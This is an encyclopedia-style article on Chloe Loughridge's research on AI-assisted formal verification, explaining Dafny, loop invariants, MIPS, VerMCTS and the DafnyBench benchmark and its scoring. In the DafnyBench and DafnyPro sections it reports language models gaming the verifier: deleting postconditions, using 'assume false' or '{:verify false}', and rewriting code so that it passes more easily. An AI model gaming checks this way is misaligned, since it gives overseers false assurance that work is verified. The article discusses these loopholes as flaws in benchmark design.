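# Chloe Loughridge: Research on Formal Verification and AI Safety

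## Education, affiliations and published work

Chloe Loughridge is a researcher who works on AI and formal verification, which uses machine-checked mathematical proofs to show that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. Loughridge was in Harvard College's class of 2024 and that year co-wrote four papers on producing programs automatically or proving them correct with the help of AI. Most of the collaborators came from Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or Nada Amin's at Harvard.

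Formal verification is of interest to AI safety because a proof shows that a program behaves properly on every input the specification allows, not only on those someone thought to test. People have to inspect the code that language models write, and proofs that are easy to produce could replace part of that inspection. It is much harder to say whether proofs can give the same assurance about AI systems themselves.

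### The AI Safety Student Team

At Harvard, Loughridge was a member of the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). Students founded the group in spring 2022 as the Harvard AI Safety Team. By March 2023, it had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and about 50 more students in a fellowship programme, according to The Harvard Crimson. Members did research and ran reading groups each semester, including an introductory one with a curriculum they had developed with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. In *Our Mission*, the group says it aims to reduce catastrophic risks from AI "through research, education, and capacity building". Its account of members' work in summer 2024 lists Loughridge as a member and does not mention her holding any office.

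### Four papers

Two papers appeared in February 2024. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) presented MIPS, a method that turns a small trained neural network into Python code. Loughridge is sixth of its ten authors and the only one from Harvard; the other nine, including Tegmark, were at MIT. Four of the MIT authors (Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao, Vedang Lad and Ziming Liu) are credited with equal contribution.

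The other February paper came from Amin's side. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model, a verifier and a tree search to write programs together with their proofs. Loughridge is fifth of eleven authors in the May 2024 version and fourth of ten in an earlier version under a different title. Most of the eleven were at Harvard, and the others were at the Technical University of Munich, Northeastern University, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Oxford and the company Million.js. The Harvard College Research Program, which funds undergraduate research, partly supported Loughridge's work on the paper.

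*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024), released on 12 June 2024, introduced a test of whether language models can complete machine-checked proofs about software. The paper lists Loughridge and Qinyi Sun of MIT as equal contributors in alphabetical order, so the order of their names doesn't indicate who did more. Qinyi Sun is the corresponding author. Amin and Tegmark are both co-authors, which connects the two collaborations. The other co-authors came from MIT, Northeastern, Stanford, the University of California, Irvine, and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Three of them, Chuyue Sun, Ying Sheng and Md Rakib Hossain Misu, had already helped to build smaller collections of verified programs that DafnyBench includes.

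AI Safety Student Team's *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024) describes Loughridge as a first author of DafnyBench and lists the paper under "other technical work". It presents the benchmark as part of a larger project on using formal verification to develop reliable and safe AI, and suggests that AI assistance may lower the cost of verifying software. The student group is celebrating its members, and it links the benchmark to safe AI more directly than the paper's introduction does. There, Loughridge and colleagues base their case on software bugs and the expense of proofs.

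*dafny-annotator* (Poesia, Loughridge and Amin, November 2024) describes a tool that adds the lines a verifier needs to find a proof. Gabriel Poesia was at Stanford. Loughridge, the second author, again had support from the Harvard College Research Program.

DafnyBench, by Loughridge and colleagues, appears in the 2024 programme of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. On 19 January 2025 it had an 18-minute slot at a workshop on the Dafny programming language, part of the POPL conference in Denver. The same session included talks on VerMCTS and dafny-annotator, so three of the four papers were on the programme that afternoon. The programme names every author for each talk but does not say who spoke. DafnyBench appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later in 2025.

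Anthropic, an AI company, lists a red-teaming project (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) by Loughridge and others in a 2026 job posting for its Fellows Program, a four-month funded research placement. The posting includes it among past projects and names Jon Kutasov and Joe Benton as mentors. The conference profile *Chloe Loughridge* gives Harvard University as Loughridge's affiliation, but its only entries are the three workshop talks from January 2025. No professional page found as of December 2026 states a current affiliation.

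### What it takes to verify a program

Three of the four papers depend on a few ideas about proof. Programmers mostly rely on testing, which misses some errors. Loughridge and colleagues mention the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket and a security flaw that went undiscovered for 25 years in Bash, a standard Unix program for running commands. A formal verifier tries to prove that a program always satisfies its specification. According to Poesia and colleagues, if the proof succeeds, any remaining errors, apart from problems with speed, must be in the specification.

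Loughridge and colleagues estimate that formally verifying a program can easily take people over ten times as much effort as writing it. CompCert is a C compiler that its makers proved correct with the proof assistant Coq. Its proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

Dafny is meant to reduce the work of proving programs correct. Microsoft Research developed the language, and Amazon's Automated Reasoning group now supports it, according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026). Coq users have to write the proof themselves, whereas Dafny's verifier translates the program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically tries to prove or disprove them.

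A Dafny specification consists of two kinds of line. A `requires` line is a precondition, which must be true before the method (Dafny's word for a procedure) starts. An `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must be true when the method finishes. One example from Poesia and colleagues finds the largest number in an array (a numbered row of values). It has the precondition `a.Length >= 1`, because an empty array has no largest number.

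The example in the DafnyBench paper is a short program called LinearSearch. It takes an array `a` and a yes-or-no test `P`, and looks for the position `n` of an element that passes the test. Positions start at zero, so the last element is at `a.Length - 1`. The code sets `n` to 0 and loops while `n` differs from `a.Length`. Each pass applies the test to `a[n]`, the element at position `n`. If the element passes, the method returns `n`. Otherwise, `n` goes up by one.

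LinearSearch needs no precondition, since it works on any array. It has three postconditions:

- `0 <= n <= a.Length`. The answer is a position in the array or, at most, one place past the end.
- `n == a.Length || P(a[n])`. Either `n` is one place past the end, which signals that the search found nothing, or the element at `n` passes the test.
- `forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> !P(a[i])`. No element before position `n` passes the test.

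A method that always returns `a.Length` without searching satisfies the first two postconditions for every array. The third postcondition excludes it, because `a.Length` is the wrong answer if some element passes the test. The third also makes `n` the first match rather than just any match. If the programmer had forgotten it, Dafny would have verified this method, and the proof would have been valid.

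### Why the verifier needs hints

A person reading the loop can see that it works, but the loop is hard to verify because it may run any number of times, and a proof cannot go through every possible array length. Dafny instead reasons about a single arbitrary pass. It relies mainly on the loop invariants for what it can assume about earlier passes. These are statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. LinearSearch has two, `0 <= n <= a.Length` and `forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> !P(a[i])`, which repeat the first and third postconditions as claims about the search while it is still running.

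With these two lines, the proof is short. Before the loop starts, `n` is 0, so the first invariant holds, and the second holds because there are no positions before 0. Now suppose both hold at the start of some pass. The loop is still running, so `n` is not `a.Length`. By the first invariant, `n` must be smaller than `a.Length`, so `a[n]` exists and the program can safely read it. If that element fails the test, `n` goes up by one. It is still at most `a.Length`, and every element before position `n` has failed the test, so both invariants hold again.

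The method can end in two ways. If it stops in the middle of the loop, the element at `n` has passed the test. If the loop runs to its end, `n` equals `a.Length`. Either result establishes the second postcondition, and the invariants establish the other two in both cases.

Without the first invariant, Dafny cannot rule out that `n` is past the end of the array when the code reads `a[n]`. Without the second, it cannot prove the third postcondition, because nothing records that the earlier elements failed. In either case, verification fails even though the code is correct.

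Invariants are one of the two kinds of hint. The other is the `assert` line, which states a fact that should hold at one particular point, so that the verifier can prove it there and use it in the rest of the proof. (The later version of the DafnyBench paper uses "annotations" instead of "hints".) Neither kind changes what the program computes. Dafny also has to prove each hint before relying on it, so a false invariant makes verification fail and cannot get a faulty program verified. Hints are therefore comparatively safe to request from an unreliable language model, because a bad one only wastes time.

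Hints are hard for people to write. Poesia and colleagues say that writing them requires knowledge of logic that most developers have never studied, as well as a sense of what triggers the automated prover. *DafnyPro* (2026), which describes a more recent system for generating hints, still calls writing them by hand tedious and time-consuming.

### Finding hints by trial and error

The dafny-annotator tool uses a language model for this job and checks its suggestions with Dafny. The model reads the program and proposes several hints without saying where they belong. The tool tries each hint wherever the grammar allows, with invariants in every loop and assertions after every statement, and keeps the first hint and position that Dafny accepts. It repeats this up to five times in the experiments, stopping early if Dafny proves the postconditions. The model cannot rewrite the program. *DafnyPro*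 reports that in systems where a model produces the whole annotated program, the model sometimes changes the code to get it past the verifier.

Poesia and colleagues removed the hints from 326 methods they had set aside from the DafnyBench collection, then tested the tool on the 83 that Dafny could not verify without help. The tool, guided by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, succeeded on 13 of them (15.7%).

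More training helped, but little training data was available, so the team had GPT-4o come up with ideas for programs, write them in Dafny, add hints and propose changes, and used Dafny to check the results. This produced 699 programs for $10. Dafny could fully verify 46 of them, and the rest still contained hints that it had accepted. Training Llama on these programs and 1,000 from DafnyBench raised its success rate to 50.6%, or 42 methods. Training on the synthetic programs alone gave a success rate of 27.7%, and training on the DafnyBench programs alone gave no improvement.

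It is less clear how much of this is due to the synthetic data. A second model, CodeLlama 7B, scored 39.8% after training on all the DafnyBench programs, and adding the synthetic ones did not change its score. They did help CodeLlama when it had only a quarter or a half of the DafnyBench programs to learn from, which fits the idea that they make up for a shortage. But the smaller differences could well be noise. With 83 methods, a single success changes the score by more than a percentage point, and Llama's results with DafnyBench alone rose and then fell as the training set grew.

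Poesia and colleagues also say that hints are often not the main difficulty in writing verified programs. Their tool starts from a finished specification, and many of the test programs already included helper lemmas, which are smaller results that a developer would normally have to think of and state first.

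## Two ways to produce programs that can be proved correct

Hints are useful only once somebody has written a program and a specification. The two papers from February 2024 start without a program. MIPS trains a neural network on examples of correct answers and converts the network into Python. In the other paper's tree search, a language model works from an English description to write a program, a specification and a proof, while a verifier checks the pieces.

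### Turning a trained network into code

Training sets the numbers inside a neural network, called weights, but people generally cannot tell from them what procedure the network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of networks' internal workings to learn how they compute their outputs. Researchers had mostly done this by hand, one small network at a time. Michaud and colleagues wanted to automate it for simple tasks and produce code that people could verify.

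They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers as a memory, called the hidden state. Two functions define such a network:

- *h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ) combines the previous hidden state with the current item to give the new hidden state.
- *y*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ) computes the current answer from the hidden state.

A program with a loop has the same structure. Its variables correspond to the hidden state, and each pass through the loop updates them. To write the program, MIPS has to identify the variables and the rules that update them, which it does in four steps.

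MIPS looks for the smallest network that works. Five numbers describe a network's size: how many numbers are in the hidden state, and the width and depth of both *f* and *g*. MIPS ranks about 75 million combinations of these numbers from simple to complex. At each size it tries, it trains five networks from different random starting points. It moves up the ranking until a network gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 samples, then works back down to find the simplest size that succeeds.

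The weights of a trained network tend to look random, partly because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, one can multiply the hidden state by any invertible matrix and adjust the other weights to cancel the effect. MIPS uses this freedom to choose a simpler set of weights, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For the task of adding up the last five numbers, the code extracted without this simplification uses constants such as 198 and 483. With it, the five variables hold the last five numbers, and the program adds them.

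**MIPS maps the hidden states to whole numbers or bits.** A network's hidden state could in principle take any value, but on simple tasks the values that occur tend to fall into tight clusters or onto a regular grid. Suppose a hidden state consists of one number, and the values that occur are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, all multiples of 1.5, so the spacing is 1.5. Since 1.7 is 1.5 × 1 + 0.2, the offset is 0.2, and the four values stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method still works even though 3 never came up in training. When the hidden state consists of several numbers, MIPS applies the same idea to a grid in several dimensions, which may be slanted.

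MIPS handles bits differently. Two bits have four possible combinations, so it looks for four clusters, tries all 24 ways of labelling them and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. With three bits there are 40,320 labellings, and with four there are about 21 trillion, so this step would have to change before MIPS could handle much more memory.

Once the hidden states are whole numbers or bits, the functions *f* and *g* become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them. For bits, it compares a few standard ways of writing the function. For whole numbers, it first tries a linear formula, then a brute-force search through expressions of up to six symbols. MIPS then puts the results into a Python template that supplies the loop.

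### The binary adder

The program that MIPS extracted for binary addition is short enough to check by hand. It reads two ten-bit numbers, lowest bit first, and starts with a carry of 0. In each column it applies two rules, which look like this with clearer variable names:

```python
output = carry ^ first_bit ^ second_bit
carry = carry + first_bit + second_bit > 1
```

The symbol `^` means "exclusive or", so the output bit is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The carry into the next column is 1 when at least two of them are 1. This is the way children learn to add in columns, and engineers call it a ripple-carry adder. To add 3 (1, 1, 0, ...) and 1 (1, 0, 0, ...), the program does the following:

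| Column | Carry in | Bit of 3 | Bit of 1 | Output bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The remaining columns are all 0, so the output is 0, 0, 1 and then zeros, which is 4.

Michaud and colleagues then proved manually in Dafny that the adder is correct, starting by converting the Python code to Dafny. The specification uses Dafny's built-in ten-bit numbers, and its main postcondition requires the program's output to equal the result of Dafny's own addition.

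The proof needs a loop invariant that tracks the carry. The invariant is that a column receives a carry exactly when both input bits in the previous column were 1, or when only one was 1 and the output bit was 0. (In the second case, the output bit is 0 because the previous column had itself received a carry.) A second invariant is that every output bit so far equals the exclusive or of its two input bits and the carry into its column. When the loop ends, the two invariants together describe the whole output, and Dafny can compare it with ordinary addition.

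Michaud and colleagues say this shows that the program correctly adds "any" binary numbers, not just those in the test set. Dafny checked a little less than that, because the preconditions require both inputs to have exactly ten bits, and both the program and the specification drop any carry out of the last column. A computer could also have run the program on all 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers. The invariants don't depend on the number ten, and a proof for longer inputs looks feasible, but the published one doesn't cover them. It is best seen as a demonstration that a person can verify code extracted from a network. Michaud and colleagues say that this work should ideally be automated too.

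### The test against GPT-4 Turbo

In January 2024 the team compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, on 62 small tasks. Each task turns one or two lists of numbers into another list, for example by keeping a running total. A task counted as solved only if the resulting Python program was right every time.

| | GPT-4 Turbo solved it | GPT-4 Turbo did not |
|---|---|---|
| **MIPS solved it** | 19 | 13 |
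| **MIPS did not** | 11 | 19 |

MIPS therefore solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo 30. Binary addition was among the 13 that only MIPS solved.

These numbers are weak evidence of which approach is better. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts at each task, but it had to work out the rule from a pair of ten-item lists. The networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. The team also discarded tasks that its networks could not learn perfectly, so 32 out of 62 measures how often MIPS can extract an algorithm that a network has already learned. Michaud and colleagues write that the benchmark "can never show that MIPS outperforms any large language model", because language models can write complicated programs far outside this class of tasks. They wanted to know whether MIPS could solve some tasks that a language model could not, and in January 2024 it could.

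The failures are more informative. Michaud and colleagues list the part of MIPS responsible for each task in the journal version, which appeared in *Entropy* in December 2024. MIPS solved 17 of the 18 tasks that called for a linear formula and 10 of the 15 that called for a formula on bits. It solved only 5 of the 27 that relied on the wider search for formulas. (It was not expected to solve the other two.)

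The formula search can fail because an earlier step went wrong. Sometimes the hidden states are close to a grid but so noisy or distorted that a few entries in the lookup table are wrong. A person could still guess the rule from the table, but the search fails unless a formula fits every entry. This happened on the task of subtracting the previous number's absolute value from the current one's. In other cases, there is no grid to find because the network stores information in continuous variables instead of whole numbers. This happened on tasks that involved finding the number that had appeared most often.

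### Extending the method to transformers

MIPS relies on recurrent networks. This is a serious restriction because modern language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier items. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) builds on MIPS with a transformer designed to be easy to convert into code. Its attention parts can only copy a value from another position, and separate small networks do arithmetic, usually on two values at a time. During training, the choice of which values to use gradually becomes all-or-nothing. The extracted programs scored 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Unlike MIPS, the method also handles continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object.

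It still has trouble with some of the same tasks as MIPS, including balanced parentheses and division by three. Its binary adder scored 0.99, where MIPS had scored 1.00. That difference would be negligible for most uses of machine learning, but an adder that is wrong 1% of the time cannot be proved correct.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate the whole of a small, standard transformer into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is exact if layer normalisation, one step of the network's arithmetic, is exactly linear, and approximate if it is only close to linear. In both cases, the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. They then remove parts that make little difference to the output. This often produces short, readable programs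 for networks that still work on longer inputs than they saw in training. It doesn't succeed on networks that fail on longer inputs, which suggests that those networks have not learned a simple algorithm.

Huang and colleagues count a program as faithful if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) moves closer to real language models and uses approximate matches. A language model reads examples of one attention component's behaviour and writes Python programs that imitate it. For a substantial fraction of components, the researchers can replace the component with such a program and the model's behaviour changes little.

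So far, methods that apply to more realistic networks have produced less exact copies. These copies are good enough for understanding a network, but a proof about a copy applies to the network only to the extent that the two agree.

### Searching for a program and its proof together

The other February paper leaves the inside of the network alone. Brandfonbrener, Raja and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Multi-Step Synthesis using Large Language Models and Monte Carlo Tree Search*, treat the language model as a source of suggestions and use a verifier to decide which ones to build on. (They renamed the method VerMCTS in the May version.)

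In one of their problems, the model has to define simple arithmetic expressions made of constants, variables and additions. It then writes a function that evaluates an expression and another that simplifies one by removing every "+ 0". Finally, it has to prove that simplifying an expression never changes its value. A mistake in an early definition can make the final proof impossible, and a model that writes everything in one go has no chance to correct it.

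Monte Carlo tree search is a way of exploring a large number of possibilities by spending more time on those that have gone well. Here each point in the tree is a partial program. The search repeats the following steps:

1. It selects a partial program.
2. The language model adds to it, one line at a time in Dafny, and the verifier checks the result after each line. A score of +1 means that the code so far is valid, though perhaps unfinished. A score of −1 means that it contains an error. With a score of 0, the verifier cannot tell yet, and the model writes another line.
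3. If the score is +1, the longer program joins the tree, along with a copy of the program as it was before. The copy lets the search come back later and try a different continuation. If the score is −1, or the model reaches a limit on length, the search throws the addition away.
4. The score counts towards the average for the selected program and for those it grew out of.

To select a program, the search starts at the top of the tree and moves down, choosing at each branch the option with the highest value of

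*p* · *c* · √(log *N*ₚ / *N*) + average score

where *N* is the number of visits to this option and *N*ₚ the number of visits to its parent. The square root is large for options that the search has neglected, and the constant *c* sets how much that counts. The value of *p* is 1 for a newly extended program and 0.2 for a copy, so the search prefers to press on and goes back when its progress stalls.

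In the arithmetic problem, the line `datatype Expr =` scores 0 because the definition has only begun. Adding `| Const(val: int)` makes the definition valid and raises the score to +1. A later attempt scores −1 because its evaluation function includes a clause that does not belong there. The bad clause is near the top of the function, but Dafny can only confirm the error once the function is complete, so the next several lines the model writes are wasted. A score of +1 shows only that the code is valid so far, and there may still be no way to finish it.

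Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the search on five problems, including proving that factorials are always positive and that inserting a number into a search tree keeps the tree in order. They used versions in Dafny, Coq and Lean, some with tips, for a total of 13 prompts. They ran the search ten times on each prompt with Phind-CodeLlama-34B-v2, an open model.

The search succeeded at least once within six minutes on 11 of the 13 prompts. Within ten minutes, at least half of the runs succeeded on 8 of them. The main baseline was the same model repeatedly writing whole programs. It failed all 100 attempts on each of six prompts, taking about 40 to 110 minutes per prompt. The search solved four of those six. On the search tree problem, the baseline succeeded twice in 100 attempts over 140 minutes, whereas four of the ten searches succeeded within six minutes.

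GPT-4, through ChatGPT, solved 3 of the 13 prompts without help. With a plugin that let it run the verifier, it solved 6 of the 12 prompts tested, and 10 of the 12 when it also received the problem one step at a time. A much smaller model with the search did about as well as GPT-4 with a verifier and a person to divide up the work. The test is small, and some of the successes were unreliable, with only one run in ten working on one problem. But the gap between searching and repeated sampling is probably too wide to be due to chance.

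Training the model on verifier feedback gave mixed results. After the team trained it on nine corrections of Dafny syntax, the model succeeded on the arithmetic problem in 10 of 10 runs, up from 5, but its successes on the search tree problem fell from 4 to 0.

The basic search keeps the verifier's score but discards its error message. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this a "blind" search. More recent models can read the messages and correct their own work, which has reduced the need for a tree. For *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) gave models 423 specifications in Lean and asked for code with proofs. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them in a simple loop with the verifier and a search tool for Lean's mathematical library, using up to 50 calls to the model. Yao then added a tree search in which the model decides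 where to branch. The better of its two designs solved a wider range of moderately difficult problems and used less text, but the simple loop did better on the hardest ones, where working without interruption helped.

### What each method needs and what it guarantees

MIPS needs many correct examples and a task that a small recurrent network can learn perfectly. Nobody has to describe the task in words, and the method does not draw on code written by people, so it could in principle find an algorithm that nobody knows. The 32 programs it produced passed tests, and Michaud and colleagues report a proof for one of them, which performs addition. Addition was convenient to verify because Dafny already defines it. If people can define a task only through examples, they have nothing to write in the `ensures` lines and so cannot begin verification.

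VerMCTS needs a description in words, a verifier and a language model with some knowledge of the verifier's language. Its output comes with a proof, but the model also writes the specification that the program is proved to meet. In the first version of the paper, a program counted as a success if it passed the verifier and a few simple checks, such as a minimum length. Brandfonbrener and colleagues looked through the results and found that the model rarely wrote the wrong specification.

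For the May version, they added a short "check lemma" to each problem as a safeguard. The lemma states the required property and must be proved from the model's own result, so the check fails if the model has proved something weaker. More recent systems still involve people. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code develops the specifications, programs and proofs for published algorithms, and the procedure includes human review.

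A check lemma covers only the property it states, and it relies on definitions that the model wrote. In the factorial problem, the lemma states that `fac(n) > 0` for every `n`. A function that always returns 1 would provably satisfy this lemma but would not compute factorials.

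## Testing whether language models can complete a proof: DafnyBench

DafnyBench gives the model a finished program with its specification, and the model only has to supply the hints. This avoids the risk that the model will write a weak specification.

Loughridge and colleagues built the benchmark because existing collections of verified programs were tiny. The two largest of their kind, Clover and dafny-synthesis, had 66 and 153 programs. Collections of mathematical proofs for machine learning were hundreds of times larger, with 138,000 proofs in PISA and 71,000 in CoqGym. Such collections had helped AI theorem provers raise their success rate to over 82%. Loughridge and colleagues hoped that software verification could improve in the same way and eventually cost almost nothing.

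The smaller collections had limits besides their size. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) uses handwritten textbook programs, each with a single method, and some of their specifications practically repeat the code. For example, one method computes `r := x*3` and its postcondition is `r == 3*x`, which leaves almost nothing to prove.

The dafny-synthesis collection, from *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024), is based on simple Python exercises. The researchers wrote 50 of the Dafny programs themselves, which took about 220 hours even though they had the Python solutions, and GPT-4 wrote the other 103. Loughridge and colleagues worried that a collection made this way would lean towards problems GPT-4 could already handle, so they looked for programs that people had verified for their own purposes.

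### Collecting the programs

The team downloaded the Dafny files that people had published on GitHub by the end of 2023, about 15,000 in all. Many were copies or near-copies. To find them, the team used Jaccard similarity, which treats each file as a set of short runs of symbols:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The Jaccard similarity of files *A* and *B* is the number of runs they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Comparing every pair of files directly would be slow, so the team used minhash. A hash function turns each run of symbols into a random-looking number, and the script keeps only the smallest number for each file. The probability that two files have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the team estimated it by repeating this with 250 different functions and counting how often the smallest numbers matched. The team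 aimed for a threshold of 0.5 and kept one file from each group of similar ones, which left about 5,000.

They then ran Dafny on each file and discarded those that did not verify. They also removed the Clover files, which they planned to add separately, leaving 1,112 files. Of these, 374 had no postconditions and 459 had no hints, with some lacking both. Dropping all of these left 556 files.

These came from about 120 repositories. Judging by the names, many contain university coursework, while a few contain research systems or Dafny's own libraries. Adding programs from the two earlier collections brought the total to 782:

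| Source | Programs | Verify without any hints |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 556 | 113 (20%) |
| Clover | 62 | 23 (37%) |
| dafny-synthesis | 164 | 72 (44%) |
| Total | 782 | 208 (27%) |

More than a quarter of the programs therefore don't need a model's help. Only the GitHub files were required to contain hints, and some programs from dafny-synthesis never had any. One of these calculates the *n*th hexagonal number with a formula that its postcondition repeats. It has no hints to remove, so its "hints removed" version is identical to the original.

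DafnyBench has 164 programs from a collection that contains only 153. The likely explanation is that GPT-4 produced 114 programs that Dafny could verify, Misu and colleagues rejected 11 of them after reading the postconditions, and DafnyBench included all 114 along with the 50 handwritten programs. Three of the rejected programs had postconditions that were too weak, and in the other eight GPT-4 had misunderstood the problem. As an example of a weak postcondition, Misu and colleagues give a method that was supposed to interleave three sequences but whose postcondition specified only the length of the result.

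The handwritten programs had mistakes too. Sun and colleagues could check 33 of the 50 and found 6 incorrect. Five had English descriptions that contradicted their preconditions, and the sixth had a postcondition that was too weak. These programs are still usable in DafnyBench, because the hints only have to help Dafny verify that the code meets its specification, even if that specification is wrong.

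### What the model has to do

The team deleted every `assert` and `invariant` line from each program. They did not mark where the lines had been, because a developer who needs hints would not have such marks either. The average program has about 1,900 characters, 261 of them in hints. Unlike in dafny-annotator, the model has to return the whole program with the hints in place.

Loughridge and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a binary search, which looks for a number `x` in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the part where it could be. The variables `low` and `high` mark the ends of that part. The original program has two invariants:

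- `0 <= low <= high + 1 <= a.Length` keeps the search inside the array.
- `x !in a[..low] && x !in a[high + 1..]` records that `x` is not in the parts that the search has already ruled out.

Without the hints, Dafny reports that the code might read outside the array and that it cannot prove one of the postconditions. A model can solve the task by putting the hints back or by finding different ones, as the scoring does not compare them with the original.

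A solution counts as a success if it meets three conditions:

1. Dafny verifies the program.
2. The model has kept all the preconditions and postconditions.
3. The model has not used `assume false` or `{:verify false}`.

The third condition is necessary because both commands make Dafny accept a program without a proof. `assume false` makes Dafny treat a contradiction as true, and every postcondition follows from a contradiction. `{:verify false}` turns off verification for the method it is attached to. When Loughridge and colleagues added either one to the binary search without its invariants, Dafny reported three items verified and no errors, the same message it printed for the real solution.

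The second condition blocks an even simpler shortcut, deleting whatever is hard to prove. When Misu and colleagues gave GPT-4 only a short description of each problem, Dafny verified 104 of the programs it wrote, but 48 of those had no postconditions.

Each model had up to ten attempts at each program and received Dafny's error message before each retry. The prompts asked for the "strongest possible annotations" and told the model never to modify the given lines. They differed slightly between models because Claude 3 Opus tended to add explanations that Dafny could not compile, and the team had to tell it more firmly to return only code. A full run with Claude 3 or GPT-4o cost at most $300, or about 40 cents per program.

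### The 2024 results

The scores below are percentages of all 782 programs. The last column, calculated from those scores, estimates how many of the programs that needed hints each model solved.

| Model | Score | Estimated success where hints were needed |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 26.9% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 28.0% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 44% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.8% | 45% |
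| Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% | 56% |

Take Claude 3 Opus. Dafny verified 26.9% of the programs unaided, so 73.1% needed hints. If the model kept all of the easy ones, it added another 67.8 − 26.9 = 40.9 percentage points, and 40.9 / 73.1 is about 56%. The model may have spoiled some of the easy programs by adding a false invariant. In that case, it must have solved more than 56% of the others to reach the same score. (The 26.9% is also two programs more than the 208 in the construction table, but this makes no real difference.)

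CodeLlama scored little above the baseline, which is the share of programs that verify without added hints. Loughridge and colleagues found that it could copy or slightly change these programs, but failed to add hints to those that needed them.

GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were effectively tied, since each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. Claude 3 Opus scored eight points higher, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The slightly different prompts could explain some of the gap, but probably not much.

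Companies have long since replaced the models that earned these scores. In June 2026, *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reported a success rate of 92.7%. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version of the DafnyBench paper, Loughridge and colleagues still give a best score of 68% on over 750 programs with about 53,000 lines of code.

### Where the models struggled

The best models solved about 54% of the programs on their first attempt. Their success rate levelled off at around 65% after about five attempts. Loughridge and colleagues suggest that either the models made poor use of Dafny's error messages or the problems were too hard for them.

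It is hard to say which, because no model retried without seeing the messages. Even the improvement over the first few attempts might have come from having more chances rather than from the feedback. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which allows some randomness, so a second attempt could differ from the first even if the feedback had no effect.

Success rates also fell as programs got longer. Loughridge and colleagues say that a longer program may have more to verify and need more hints, and that its parts may depend on each other in more ways. Success rates fell as more hint text was removed, too. Long programs tend to need more hints, so the two trends may largely have the same cause.

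The team may have added to the difficulty by limiting each answer to 4,096 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At three or four characters per token, that is roughly 12,000 to 16,000 characters. The model had to return the whole program, and the longest one in DafnyBench has 28,736 characters. A model could therefore fail on the longest programs even if it had found the right hints. This probably affected few programs, since the average is much shorter.

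### Errors in the files and gaps in the scoring

*DafnyPro* later reported that 70 of the 782 programs did not compile after the team removed the hints. This happened because some invariants ran over several lines. In one program, which adds 1 to each odd number in an array, the script deleted the first line of an invariant and left the next two as meaningless fragments. A model could not solve such a program if it obeyed the instruction never to modify the given lines.

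Repairing the 70 files raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate by 3.6 percentage points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 4.0. The 2024 models might have gained a similar amount, in which case their published scores are a little too low.

The scores may also be too high. The three conditions protect the specification but not the rest of the code, so a model can change the program into one that is easier to verify. *DafnyPro* gives an example from a method that rearranges an array. The original code sets `b := a+1` before a loop. A model changed this to `b := a` and added the invariant `a <= b <= n`.

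The change matters because `a` can equal `n` at the start. In the original program, `b` is then `n+1`, so the model's invariant would be false before the loop begins. The correct invariants must allow for this case, and finding them is the hard part of the task. By changing one line, the model avoided this problem and verified a different program from the one it was given.

In the binary search example, a model could replace the whole search with `return -2` and satisfy all three conditions as Loughridge and colleagues state them. The search's first postcondition requires that if the answer is a position in the array, `x` is at that position. Its second requires that if the answer is −1, `x` is not in the array. Neither restricts an answer of −2.

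*DafnyPro* says that DafnyBench's checks do not reliably catch changes to the code, but it does not report how often such changes went undetected, so it is impossible to tell whether the broken files or the altered programs had the bigger effect. The problem of altered programs is easy to fix. *DafnyPro* uses Dafny's own parser to strip the hints from the model's answer and rejects the answer unless what remains is identical to the original program. Still, a more recent test of newer models on DafnyBench, described in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), kept the original criteria so that the results would be comparable.

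### What the benchmark leaves out

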